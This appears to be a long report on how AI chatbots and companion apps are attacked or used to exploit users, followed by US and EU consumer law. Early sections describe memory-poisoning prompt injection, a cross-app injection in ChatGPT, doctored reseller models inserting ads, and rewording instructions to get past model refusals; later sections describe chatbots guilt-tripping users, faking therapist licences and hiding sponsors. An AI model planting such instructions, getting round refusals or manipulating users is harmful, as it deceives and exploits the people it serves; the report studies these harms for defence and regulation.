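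The researchers hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, computer code and other documents, 700 combinations in all. The attacker could not see the user's existing memories and took no part in the later conversation. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8 per cent of tests, and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to change how an assistant uses tools and files. When a separate program managed the assistant's memory, the attack completed all three steps and changed later conversations as intended in 41 to 74 per cent of tests.

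One of the researchers' examples of a false memory is a preference for a brand of drinks. The results show that an assistant can carry an outsider's bias into later advice, but no real shoppers took part, so the results don't measure how much that bias would increase sales.

Users may also blame the wrong company. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes an attack by one app inside ChatGPT on another. A traveller asks a malicious sightseeing app about Tokyo, and the app's reply contains a hidden instruction. When the traveller later asks for hotels in Tokyo, the instruction makes ChatGPT search a legitimate booking app for hotels in Osaka. The booking app looks broken, so the traveller may disconnect it and keep the sightseeing app. A dishonest business could drive customers away from a rival this way.

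### Cheap resellers and doctored models

Some websites resell access to several well-known chatbots, often for less than the official price. The reseller passes the user's messages to the model and the answers back, so the reseller, or a hacker who breaks into it, can alter both. Guo, Tang and Huang (2025), in *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, call this an "advertisement embedding attack". They demonstrated it by adding instructions and a list of planted answers to the user's request. When asked about investment, Gemini 2.5 then recommended a gambling site, and when asked about losing weight, it recommended a sponsor's pills.

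An attacker can also retrain an open model, which anyone may download and modify, and publish the altered copy. When Guo and colleagues did this to three small models, the models repeated almost all the planted answers. The retraining took an hour on one consumer graphics card. The planted material included false history and hate speech, and advertisements would presumably work the same way.

Guo and colleagues write that they first noticed the attack in underground markets, where criminals were distributing doctored models to send people to gambling sites. However, the source they cite for this is a 2023 demonstration by other researchers, so the evidence supports only a grade of "demonstrated". If criminals adopt the method, it will probably affect poorer people most, because they have the strongest reason to use a free or very cheap reseller.

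The researchers also tried to defend the model with a high-priority instruction to ignore any request to insert products. They say this works against a tampered request but not against a doctored model, and they give no success rate. It also couldn't help if a reseller changed the answer after the model had written it.

### A chatbot built to collect personal details

An attacker who wants personal data can publish a chatbot that asks for it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in a randomised trial with 502 adults. They wrote four sets of instructions and ran each on three open models to make 12 chatbots. Each participant chatted freely with one chatbot and learned the study's real purpose only afterwards.

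| Chatbot | How it behaved | Personal data obtained | Participants caught giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally, with no instruction to collect data | Least | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | Most, level with the user-benefit chatbot | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped with the request, then asked | Most, level with the direct chatbot | 17 |
| Sociable | Helped, sympathised, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality while asking | Less than the direct and user-benefit chatbots, but much more than the benign one | 4 |

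The last column covers 40 people whose false answers the researchers could confirm, mostly by comparing the chat with details the participants had given the recruitment site.

The paper's abstract describes social strategies as the most effective, but that is true only if the attacker wants honest answers and wants to avoid suspicion. The sociable chatbot collected fewer details than the blunter ones, but participants trusted it as much as the benign chatbot, found its questions just as relevant, and were no more likely to say they had lied to it.

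The three malicious types of chatbot requested personal data about equally often, so frequency doesn't explain the difference in suspicion. The sociable chatbot's questions followed from what the person had just said and came with sympathy. By contrast, a user-benefit chatbot was helping someone who felt awkward around colleagues when it suddenly asked for the person's name and age. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Nobody reported discomfort with the sociable chatbot, though a few found its stories about other people fake. Another participant compared talking to it to chatting with a friend on a messaging app.

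When the researchers offered people a more personalised chat in return for filling in a form, 24 per cent disclosed anything, compared with more than 90 per cent of those who talked to a malicious chatbot.

Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. They had also only just started talking to the chatbot, whereas someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may already have told it far more.

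Building such a chatbot takes little skill. The models refused a plain instruction to collect personal data but complied when it was reworded. OpenAI's store alone has more than three million custom chatbots, and it isn't known whether any were built for this purpose.

### What leaked from companion apps

Attackers can take private information from stored chats without using the chatbot to ask for it. From late August to 19 September 2025, a server used by two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, was open to anyone who had its address. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found the server, which held 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025). That is about 107 messages per user, many of them sexual. The server held no names or email addresses,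 but criminals could match its internet addresses and device identifiers with data from other leaks.

The server also held purchase records, which outsiders rarely see. One user had spent $18,000 on in-app currency. heise's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* calls this user an exception but says several others had spent similar amounts. According to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*, most purchases were far smaller, and the developer's total revenue appeared to exceed $1 million.

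If revenue was close to $1 million, the average user had spent about $2.50, so the one customer who spent $18,000 brought in as much as 7,200 average users. This fits the suspicion that a few heavy spenders matter a great deal to companion apps, but it doesn't show that the apps exploited them. The published accounts don't cover how spending was distributed across all users or whether this customer was rich, lonely or in debt.

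The leak also included login tokens, which let an app recognise a user without asking for a password again. A thief could have used them to take over accounts and spend their coins. No one has reported that this happened, but the server had already appeared in search engines that list internet-connected devices, so others may have found it before Cybernews did.

Several similar services have lost data.

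| Service | Date | What leaked | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.ai | September 2024 | 1.9 million email addresses, with requests for AI images | Hackers |
| Bondu, a maker of AI toys | January 2026 | 50,000 logs of children's chats | Anyone with a Gmail account |
| Cuties AI | March 2026 | 144,000 email addresses, with prompts for sexual images | Readers of a public hacking forum |
| MyLovely.AI | April 2026 | Emails, subscription levels and nearly 70,000 prompts from a service with 106,362 users | Readers of a dark-web forum |

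The figures come from Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach*, Privacy Guides' *Data Breach Roundup* (2026), Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* and Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026).

An email address makes extortion much easier, because the criminal knows where to send the threat. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* cites reports of active extortion attempts after the Muah.ai breach. It was unclear whether the criminals had used people's activity on the site or only the leaked addresses, which are enough for a bluff.

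General chatbot services have also exposed users' chats. A researcher told 404 Media that he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI. In October 2026, Cybernews found more than 144,000 chat logs in open storage belonging to 302.ai, which gives its customers access to many models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports no confirmed malicious access.

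### Has anyone hijacked a companion?

There is no known case in which an attacker took control of a companion chatbot and exploited a user's attachment to it. The closest evidence is a security flaw in one companion app, described in Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026). The flaw would let another app on the same phone read the conversation, insert fake messages or display a form asking for personal details. The fake messages and the form would appear in the companion's own chat window, so a lonely user who was asked for money there would have little reason to suspect a stranger.

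*AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (Williams, 2026) reports that Oversecured audited 17 companion apps and found a possible route to stored conversations in 10 of them. In one app with more than 50 million installs, an attacker could have used a malicious advertisement to reach the conversations. Oversecured reported no attacks that used these flaws. It withheld the apps' names because the developers had not yet fixed the flaws, so outsiders can't check the findings. Oversecured sells security scanning, so it benefits when developers worry about such flaws, but that doesn't mean the flaws aren't real.

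Criminals use language models to exploit affection in a different way, through romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. The researchers found that scam organisations already use language models widely, and that 87 per cent of the staff did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust, which is largely scripted conversation.

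They then tested whether a model could win that trust by itself. For a week, 22 people texted two partners they believed were human, but one was a language model. Participants trusted the model more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, compared with 18 per cent for the human operator. The group was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. And the model succeeded by pretending to be human, whereas most companion users know they are talking to software.

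Criminals may not bother hacking companion chatbots because creating a fake lover is easier than breaking into an app. But leaked companion data could help them choose victims. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers screen people for money and for signs of vulnerability such as loneliness, and a companion app's database may contain evidence of both. Interviewees in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) worried that reliance on AI companions could lead to more scams against elderly people, but they weren't reporting actual cases.

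Hijackings may also have happened and gone unnoticed. Companion apps already ask for money in affectionate language, so a user might mistake a criminal's message for one from the operator. A user who did realise might be too embarrassed to report it.

### Defences and their limits

Operators can filter out known attack phrases and mark outside text so that the model doesn't treat it as the user's instructions. Microsoft says it does both in its assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced memory poisoning but worked poorly on certain models or against attackers who adapted. An assistant could also ask for permission before storing anything it had read on a web page, though many people would probably agree without reading what it would store.

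Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, and to look through their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. Checking memories works only for people who know that they exist, and even those people may mistake a false entry such as "prefers Brand X" for something they once said.

Filters that look for harmful language do little to stop a patient manipulator. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular filters, and none flagged a single conversation, because each friendly message looks harmless on its own. Software that warns users about sharing personal data is also limited. It can't treat every disclosure as a mistake, because a person who wants advice about an illness has to describe it. Zhan and colleagues argue that developers and platforms should take more responsibility for protecting users, who can't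 evaluate every question a chatbot asks.

Breaches are the easiest of these problems to prevent. The Chattee server lacked basic access controls, which Malwarebytes says are neither difficult nor especially costly to set up. But securing a server afterwards doesn't recover conversations that someone has already copied. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has leaked, hides breaches of sexual companion sites from public searches so that a spouse or employer can't look someone up. It can't remove the files from a criminal forum. Operators could limit the damage by deleting old conversations, but they have a commercial reason to keep them, because companion apps use them to make a character seem attentive.

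## What does United States law forbid?

No federal statute deals specifically with selling by chatbots, so a case against a companion app would start from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in nearly every kind of business. The FTC used this ban when it sued Ashley Madison's operators over their fake profiles.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive or exploit anyone. An operator can therefore break the law whether its chatbot learned to manipulate users in training or was instructed to do so. But only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. A user who feels cheated has to complain to the agency or sue under some other law, usually a state one.

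### Deception and unfairness

According to the law firm Reed Smith, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decisions about a product. A company can mislead people by implication or omission as well as by lying. Under its 1983 policy statement, when a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. An advertisement aimed at children, for example, is judged by how a reasonable child would understand it. The agency does not need to find anyone who was actually misled.

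A practice can be unfair even if it doesn't create a false belief. Since 1994, the Act has treated a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The injury is usually financial, and a loss of $5 is substantial if a million people suffer it. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough. The statement also gives "undue influence" over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fake cures to cancer patients, as an example of unfairness.

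Manipulation fits the unfairness test better than the deception test, because it can work without a lie. But deception is usually easier to prove, since the FTC can compare a claim with the facts.

### A blurred picture that leads to a payment screen

The complaint against Replika describes a sale much like this: a companion character sends a free user a blurred selfie, and tapping it opens an offer of a $70 subscription.

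The picture implies that a clear version exists and that a subscriber will see it. To show deception, the FTC would begin with that claim, which an investigator could check by subscribing. If the app has no such picture, or produces a much tamer one, the claim is false. It is also plainly material, because seeing the picture is the reason to pay. The case would be strong even if the payment screen described the subscription accurately, since the FTC has long held that a seller may not attract a customer's attention with a deceptive first contact and correct the deception later.

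If the subscriber does get the picture, the FTC loses most of its deception case. It could still argue that the character's affection misleads people, but few adults believe that a program wants to share a photograph with them. The argument would be stronger if the company had advertised to teenagers or people with cognitive disabilities, because the FTC would then judge the message from their standpoint.

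Unfairness would be harder to prove against an honest version of this sale. If 20,000 people each paid $70, they spent $1.4 million, but only those who wouldn't otherwise have wanted the subscription were injured. A court would probably find that an ordinary adult could avoid the charge, because buyers saw the price and could have closed the screen. The company could also argue that previews tell people what they are buying and that subscribers pay for everyone else's free chats. The FTC would have a better answer if the company's records showed that it sent the pictures when users were distressed. A label such as "Photos cost $70 a year" would give customers the same information with much less pressure.

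### A guilt-inducing goodbye

Suppose a user says goodnight and the character replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" The statement is false, since the program has no needs. But the FTC would have to show that it is likely to mislead a reasonable user, and the operator would answer that its customers know they are talking to software. The operator's advertising could weaken that defence. Replika, for example, is introduced as a companion that "truly cares", which invites users to take such messages seriously.

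Some users also mistakenly believe that a chatbot is a real person. In February 2026, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the FTC to examine how companion chatbots affect at-risk older people. They described Mr Wongbandue, who had trouble focusing after a stroke. A companion chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a fake address to meet at. If an operator aimed its product at people in his condition, the FTC could judge messages like these by how such people would understand them.

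Injury is the weakest part of the unfairness case. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, an appeal of this kind kept people only 26 seconds longer. Lost time can count as an injury. A federal court that ruled against Amazon in 2016 over children's purchases counted the hours parents spent seeking refunds as part of their injury, but those parents had also lost money. A 26-second delay and brief guilt would probably not be enough without evidence that delayed goodbyes lead to purchases or serious harm.

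Whether users can reasonably avoid the injury depends on the tactic. A hint about "one more thing" seems much less offensive than begging, but it may be the better target for an unfairness case because, as De Freitas reported, users are less likely to notice it. The operator would have few benefits to weigh against the injury, since the tactics did not make the conversations more enjoyable. It could argue that some people want a clingy character in a story, but it could let those people switch one on.

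The same sentence puts the company at much greater legal risk when someone is cancelling a subscription, because a separate law covers that situation. If pleading led 50,000 people to put off cancelling a $10-a-month subscription by two months, they would pay an extra $1 million.

### Subscriptions

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), passed in 2010, applies to negative options, which are offers where the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to be charged. Most free trials and automatically renewing subscriptions work this way. The act requires online sellers to clearly disclose all important terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

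The FTC can also seek more money under ROSCA than under the general ban. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't recover money for consumers through its usual route to court. It can still get refunds for ordinary deception, but by a slower route. Under ROSCA, it can seek refunds directly, along with civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A company therefore risks losing much more money by manipulating people into a subscription than into a longer chat.

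In 2024 the FTC adopted a wider "click to cancel" rule that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before its main provisions took effect. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026) explains that the court objected to the FTC's procedure, because the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits. The court did not decide that companies have a right to make cancellation difficult.

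The FTC restored the older version of the rule in February 2026. That version dates from 1973 and covers product-of-the-month plans, in which a company ships goods and bills people who don't refuse them in time, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). It offers little help to someone trying to leave a chatbot. On 11 March the FTC restarted the rulemaking by asking the public whether it should amend the rule, with comments due by 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Another law firm, BCLP, says the process will take years.

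The FTC still enforces much the same principles through ROSCA and the general ban. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that roughly 30 states also have their own subscription laws.

In the largest case, the FTC alleged that Amazon had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and then made those who wanted to cancel go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The order also requires a clear button for declining Prime, and the button may no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". A companion app's button saying "No, I don't care if Luna is lonely" would be a more emotional version of this. The order binds only Amazon, but it suggests what the FTC would demand of other companies.

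The case against Match Group, which owns the dating site Match.com, is closer to companion apps. Free users had to subscribe to read messages. The FTC alleged that Match had told them someone was interested in them even when it had already flagged the sender as a likely fraudster. In 2022 a judge dismissed those claims under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users write. The remaining claims concerned difficult cancellation, a guarantee with poorly disclosed conditions, and customers who lost access to their accounts after disputing a charge. Match settled them for $14 million in August 2025.

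Section 230 should protect a companion app less, because the company's own model writes the messages. An operator might argue that users created the characters, as they do on Character.AI, but users don't write the replies. Courts have not settled the question.

In June 2026 the FTC sued a group of companies doing business as Genesis Tech, whose products include Wisey, a self-help course for people with ADHD, and Nebula, which sells horoscopes and chats with psychics. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the agency alleges that the group advertises personalised services for a small one-time payment, hides the recurring charges and makes cancellation difficult or impossible. Wisey, Nebula and three other product lines brought in nearly $250 million worldwide between early 2023 and mid-2025.

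These are still allegations. The case involves people with an attention disorder and people looking for personal guidance, but the FTC didn't need to argue that they were manipulated, because a hidden recurring charge is unlawful whatever the customer's state of mind. The FTC could take the same approach to companion apps. Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five apps they audited were unclear about how to unsubscribe, though an operator might reply that people who subscribed through Apple or Google can cancel in their phone's settings.

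ROSCA doesn't cover a one-time purchase of coins or gems, because the seller isn't treating the buyer's silence as consent to further charges. For those purchases, the FTC has to rely on the bans on deceptive and unfair practices.

### Children's purchases inside apps

The FTC has used the unfairness test successfully when children spent their parents' money.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | Outcome |
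|---|---|---|
| Apple | A parent's password opened a 15-minute window for further purchases, which Apple didn't explain | At least $32.5 million in refunds (2014) |
| Google | Children could buy items without a parent's authorisation | At least $19 million in refunds (2014) |
| Amazon | The same, for apps in its own store | Court ruling in 2016; up to $70 million in refunds |
| Epic Games, maker of Fortnite | Confusing buttons, purchases without parental consent, locked accounts after disputed charges | $245 million (2022) |
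| Cognosphere, publisher of Genshin Impact | Random-draw prizes with misleading odds and confusing currencies | $20 million (2025) |

These cases meet the unfairness test better than the blurred picture does. The injury was a charge on a bank card. Parents couldn't reasonably avoid it because they didn't know a purchase was possible or taking place. A password prompt would have prevented most of the harm with little burden, so the convenience of buying without one didn't outweigh the injury.

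The Genshin Impact order is the most relevant to companion apps. It bars the company from selling random draws to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent, and requires it to disclose the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies. Linky sells random draws, and Replika has two currencies. The order doesn't bind either app, and neither is known to have copied the practices that led to it.

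The cases give more protection to the person who pays than to the person who is persuaded to buy. A 15-year-old who spends her own birthday money because a character says it feels sad has authorised the purchase, so the FTC would have to find a false claim or persuade a court that a girl her age couldn't reasonably resist, which none of the five cases decided.

### The FTC's advice on emotional bonds

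In a 2024 blog post, *Succor Borne Every Minute*, Michael Atleson, a lawyer in the FTC's advertising division, warned companies not to manipulate people through their attachment to a chatbot, for example by inducing them to pay for more services or steering them to affiliated businesses. On cancellation, he wrote that a bot shouldn't plead not to be turned off. He also told companies to label paid content in chats, and noted that human-like design could lead people into harmful choices "even if inadvertently".

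Atleson's advice would cover both the blurred picture and a tearful response to cancellation. But the advice came in a staff blog post, which did not have the force of law. Companies could learn from it how some of the agency's lawyers read the Act, and a judge could have disagreed with those lawyers.

Atleson's post carries even less weight now. The Trump administration has removed AI-related posts published under the previous chair, Lina Khan, including "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. It isn't clear whether the agency removed Atleson's post too, but New York University's law school has republished it. The Act hasn't changed, so a future FTC could bring the cases he described, but his post can't be taken as the present commission's policy.

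### The inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to send questions about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they earn income from engagement. It also asked how they develop and approve characters, test for harm, and use what people disclose in conversation, according to a list by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The answers could supply much of the information outsiders lack, such as whether a company knew that its characters plead with users who try to leave.

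The FTC has not yet published any findings from the inquiry. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that he expected to release the report "sometime next year", although he said such studies usually take about five years. He wants to understand the market before suing anyone, and plans to rely on established law against deception, unfairness and false advertising.

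There is a reasonable case for this caution, because companion apps change quickly and a badly chosen lawsuit could set a precedent that protects the practices it was meant to stop. But the general tests already apply, and the agency doesn't need a two-year study to find out whether an app that shows a user a blurred picture delivers the promised one. The inquiry also leaves out the operators of the apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, whose income depends more directly on users' attachment.

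In October 2026, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. These subpoenas are separate from its inquiry into companion chatbots.

### Hidden sponsors

The FTC may have strengthened the law on sponsored recommendations in July 2026, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. In the draft, the FTC argues that users expect an AI system to serve their objectives, and that a company is likely to deceive them if it steers answers toward other goals without adequate warning.

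Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised Khan at the FTC, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the same reasoning applies to paid product recommendations. If users reasonably expect recommendations to serve their interests, a company that secretly favours paying partners deceives them too. This would cover a flight-booking chatbot that hid its sponsors, as many did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

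The argument depends on finding an implied promise of impartiality. Moriarty cites a case about International Harvester tractors that could spurt fuel and burn people. The commission refused to treat the company's mere silence about the danger as deceptive, because almost any silence could then be deceptive, and instead treated it as unfair. A chatbot company might likewise argue that it never promised neutral advice, but this would be harder to argue if it advertised an assistant that works for the user.

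An operator could also comply with the proposal easily by disclosing the sponsorship. Labels made little difference to what people chose in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, so the operator could keep most of the sales.

### Chatbots that claim to be therapists

*In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) concerns a much simpler kind of deception, by "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, where users can design chatbots. The Consumer Federation of America and about 20 other groups sent the complaint to the FTC and state authorities in June 2025. The most popular therapist character on Character.AI had 46 million interactions.

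The groups tested the characters. One on Meta's service claimed to be licensed in dozens of places. On Character.AI, the groups created a trauma therapist and specified that it had no licence, but it still said it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number. Other characters promised confidentiality, although the companies' policies allowed the companies to use chats for purposes including marketing. A person who tells a supposed therapist about a gambling problem could therefore be providing information that helps someone sell to them.

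These claims satisfy the deception test more easily than a companion's declarations of love, because whether a licence exists is a question of fact and matters a great deal to someone choosing a therapist. The intended audience includes people in distress, so the FTC could judge the claims by how those people would understand them. The companies can argue that users designed the characters and that on-screen notices warned people they were talking to AI. But the groups' own character contradicted its designers' instructions, and a notice that the therapist is an AI doesn't correct a false promise of confidentiality.

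404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports that the staff of four senators reproduced many of the earlier findings about Meta. Meta then scripted its chatbots to say they had no licence when asked, and even some characters unrelated to therapy began to give the same answer. The complaint has led to no known FTC action against either company, but Texas's attorney general opened an investigation of both in August 2025.

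The Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress. That doesn't make every wellbeing app unlawful, but experts told GAO that some developers refer to therapeutic methods in ways that can mislead people into expecting care comparable to a professional's.

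### State laws

States have moved faster than Congress. By June 2026, more than 35 had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, by MLex's count, and at least seven had enacted rules on how chatbots interact with minors. The laws differ most in whether they regulate a chatbot's disclosures or its behavior.

| Law | Who is covered | Selling or manipulative engagement | Who can sue | In force |
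|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion-chatbot users; extra duties for known minors | No rule on selling; minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours | Anyone the violation injures, for at least $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Users of AI companions | No rule on selling; a notice that the companion isn't human, repeated every three hours | The attorney general | 5 November 2025 |
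| Utah HB 452 | Users of mental-health chatbots | Advertisements need labels; operators may not use what a person says to target them | The state's consumer-protection division | 7 May 2025 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Companion-chatbot users; the rules on manipulation protect minors | Bans guilt at goodbyes, and requests for purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship | The attorney general and injured consumers | 1 January 2027 |

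Connecticut, which passed SB 5 in 2026, is also among the states that MLex lists as restricting chatbots' interactions with minors.

Only Washington's law names the two practices analysed above. A character would break it by expressing loneliness when a child says goodbye, or by saying that a purchase is needed to save the friendship. A parent could show a violation without proving substantial injury, as the federal unfairness test requires, but the family could sue under the state's consumer law only if it had lost money or property. The blurred selfie might not break the law if the character offers the picture without suggesting that the relationship depends on it. This part of the law doesn't protect adults, even those who are lonely or ill.

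Utah's law deals most directly with advertising, but it covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy. For example, it bars an operator from choosing a product to advertise because a user has mentioned insomnia. However, the operator may use such a disclosure to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, which may leave some room to promote its premium plan.

An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have stopped companion chatbots from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed this provision before passing the bill. In June 2026 they were advancing another expansion of the state's chatbot rules, which would ban using chatbot outputs to children for advertising, according to Fortune (2026).

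### Do reminders that a chatbot isn't human help?

Most of the bills states have considered rely on transparency, including regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the CDT told Karpas that this misunderstands how people use chatbots, because nearly all users already know they are talking to a machine and respond emotionally anyway. If she is right, New York's notice does nothing about the begging and the sales offers.

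The timing also weakens such notices. A reminder that comes after three hours would not reach someone who chats for 80 minutes, the daily average that Character.AI once reported.

Luria's argument is strongest for adults who understand the technology. Mr Wongbandue evidently needed to be told that he was talking to a machine, and young children may too. For them a notice at the start has little downside, though one line probably wouldn't outweigh a character that keeps insisting it is real. Disclosing a sponsor also differs from disclosing that the speaker is a machine, because most users don't already know about the sponsor.

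In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) favours transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. Ambrose opposes blanket bans and age checks, and argues that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with a confusing patchwork of rules while protecting children poorly. Washington State's law is arguably the kind of targeted safeguard Ambrose wants, since it bans particular tactics but still lets children use the product.

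Companies may argue that bans on chatbot conduct violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Rules requiring notices mostly avoid this risk. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, one federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Moriarty recounts that Ferguson took the other side in an earlier case about Snapchat's chatbot, writing that the FTC's complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. The Constitution does not protect false or misleading advertising, so a rule against fake pleas tied to a purchase should be easier to defend than one against clinginess in general.

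### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws by replacing them with a federal rule or by forbidding states to regulate a subject. It has resisted doing so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a bill.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws with an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides them. He also asked for a legislative proposal for Congress, but said it shouldn't displace state laws on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

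The FTC responded in July 2026 with a proposed statement that says federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict. Its example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed and replaced. Moriarty finds the argument weak even for that law, because a company could comply with both federal and state law by disclosing what it had done. Tech Policy Press likewise describes the agency's power in this area as limited.

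The argument would be weaker still against the companion laws, because requiring a notice that a chatbot isn't human, or banning it from pretending to feel abandoned, doesn't force a company to deceive its customers. The notice is true, and the ban stops the company from making a false statement.

Congress poses a more serious threat to the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would block state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies. Whether either draft would override state laws on companion chatbots depends on its exceptions, and the exception with the most support is for child safety. In April 2026 the Senate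 Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a separate bill to ban minors from using companion chatbots, though committee members expected it to have difficulty becoming law. Until Congress overrides the state laws, companies have to obey them as they take effect.

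## What does European Union law forbid, and what would the new proposals add?

The European Union also has no law specifically for companion chatbots, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service pointed out in May. Still, EU consumer law suits cases of emotional selling better than the Federal Trade Commission Act does, because EU regulators don't have to prove substantial injury. The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative systems, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

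The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two more laws in 2026, the KIDS Act on 17 September and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Neither is in force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on both and may change them.

### Consumer law in force

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers any business that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the business is based. Each member state has written it into national law, so a French Replika user relies on a French statute and an Italian user on an Italian one, with largely the same content. The Directive forbids:

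- **Misleading practices**, which give false or deceptive information or leave out something the consumer needs to know, such as the commercial purpose of a message.
- **Aggressive practices**, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair the consumer's freedom of choice significantly. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on someone, even without any threat of force.
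- **Other unfair practices**, which fall short of the care and honesty that people can reasonably expect from a trader and materially distort consumers' economic behaviour.

A misleading or aggressive practice is unlawful if it is likely to make people take a "transactional decision" that they wouldn't otherwise have taken, such as buying a product or keeping a subscription. An annex also lists practices that are unfair whatever their effect.

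Unlike the FTC in an unfairness case, a European regulator doesn't have to show that the loss was large or weigh it against the benefits of the practice. A €10 purchase can be enough. Authorities can also stop a practice without proving that the company intended it or was negligent, so it is no defense that a chatbot learned a sales tactic in training. A 2019 amendment also requires member states to give harmed consumers their own remedies, including compensation and the right to end the contract.

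### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

Courts normally judge a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is assumed under EU law to be reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside its loans, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. A company therefore can't assume that all its customers are perfectly rational, though the court did not make every appeal to a bias unlawful.

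The Directive sets a more protective standard when a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Regulators then judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. Children qualify easily, but loneliness, bereavement and debt are not on the list. The Commission's 2021 guidance interprets the list broadly enough to include temporary circumstances, though the guidance doesn't bind the courts.

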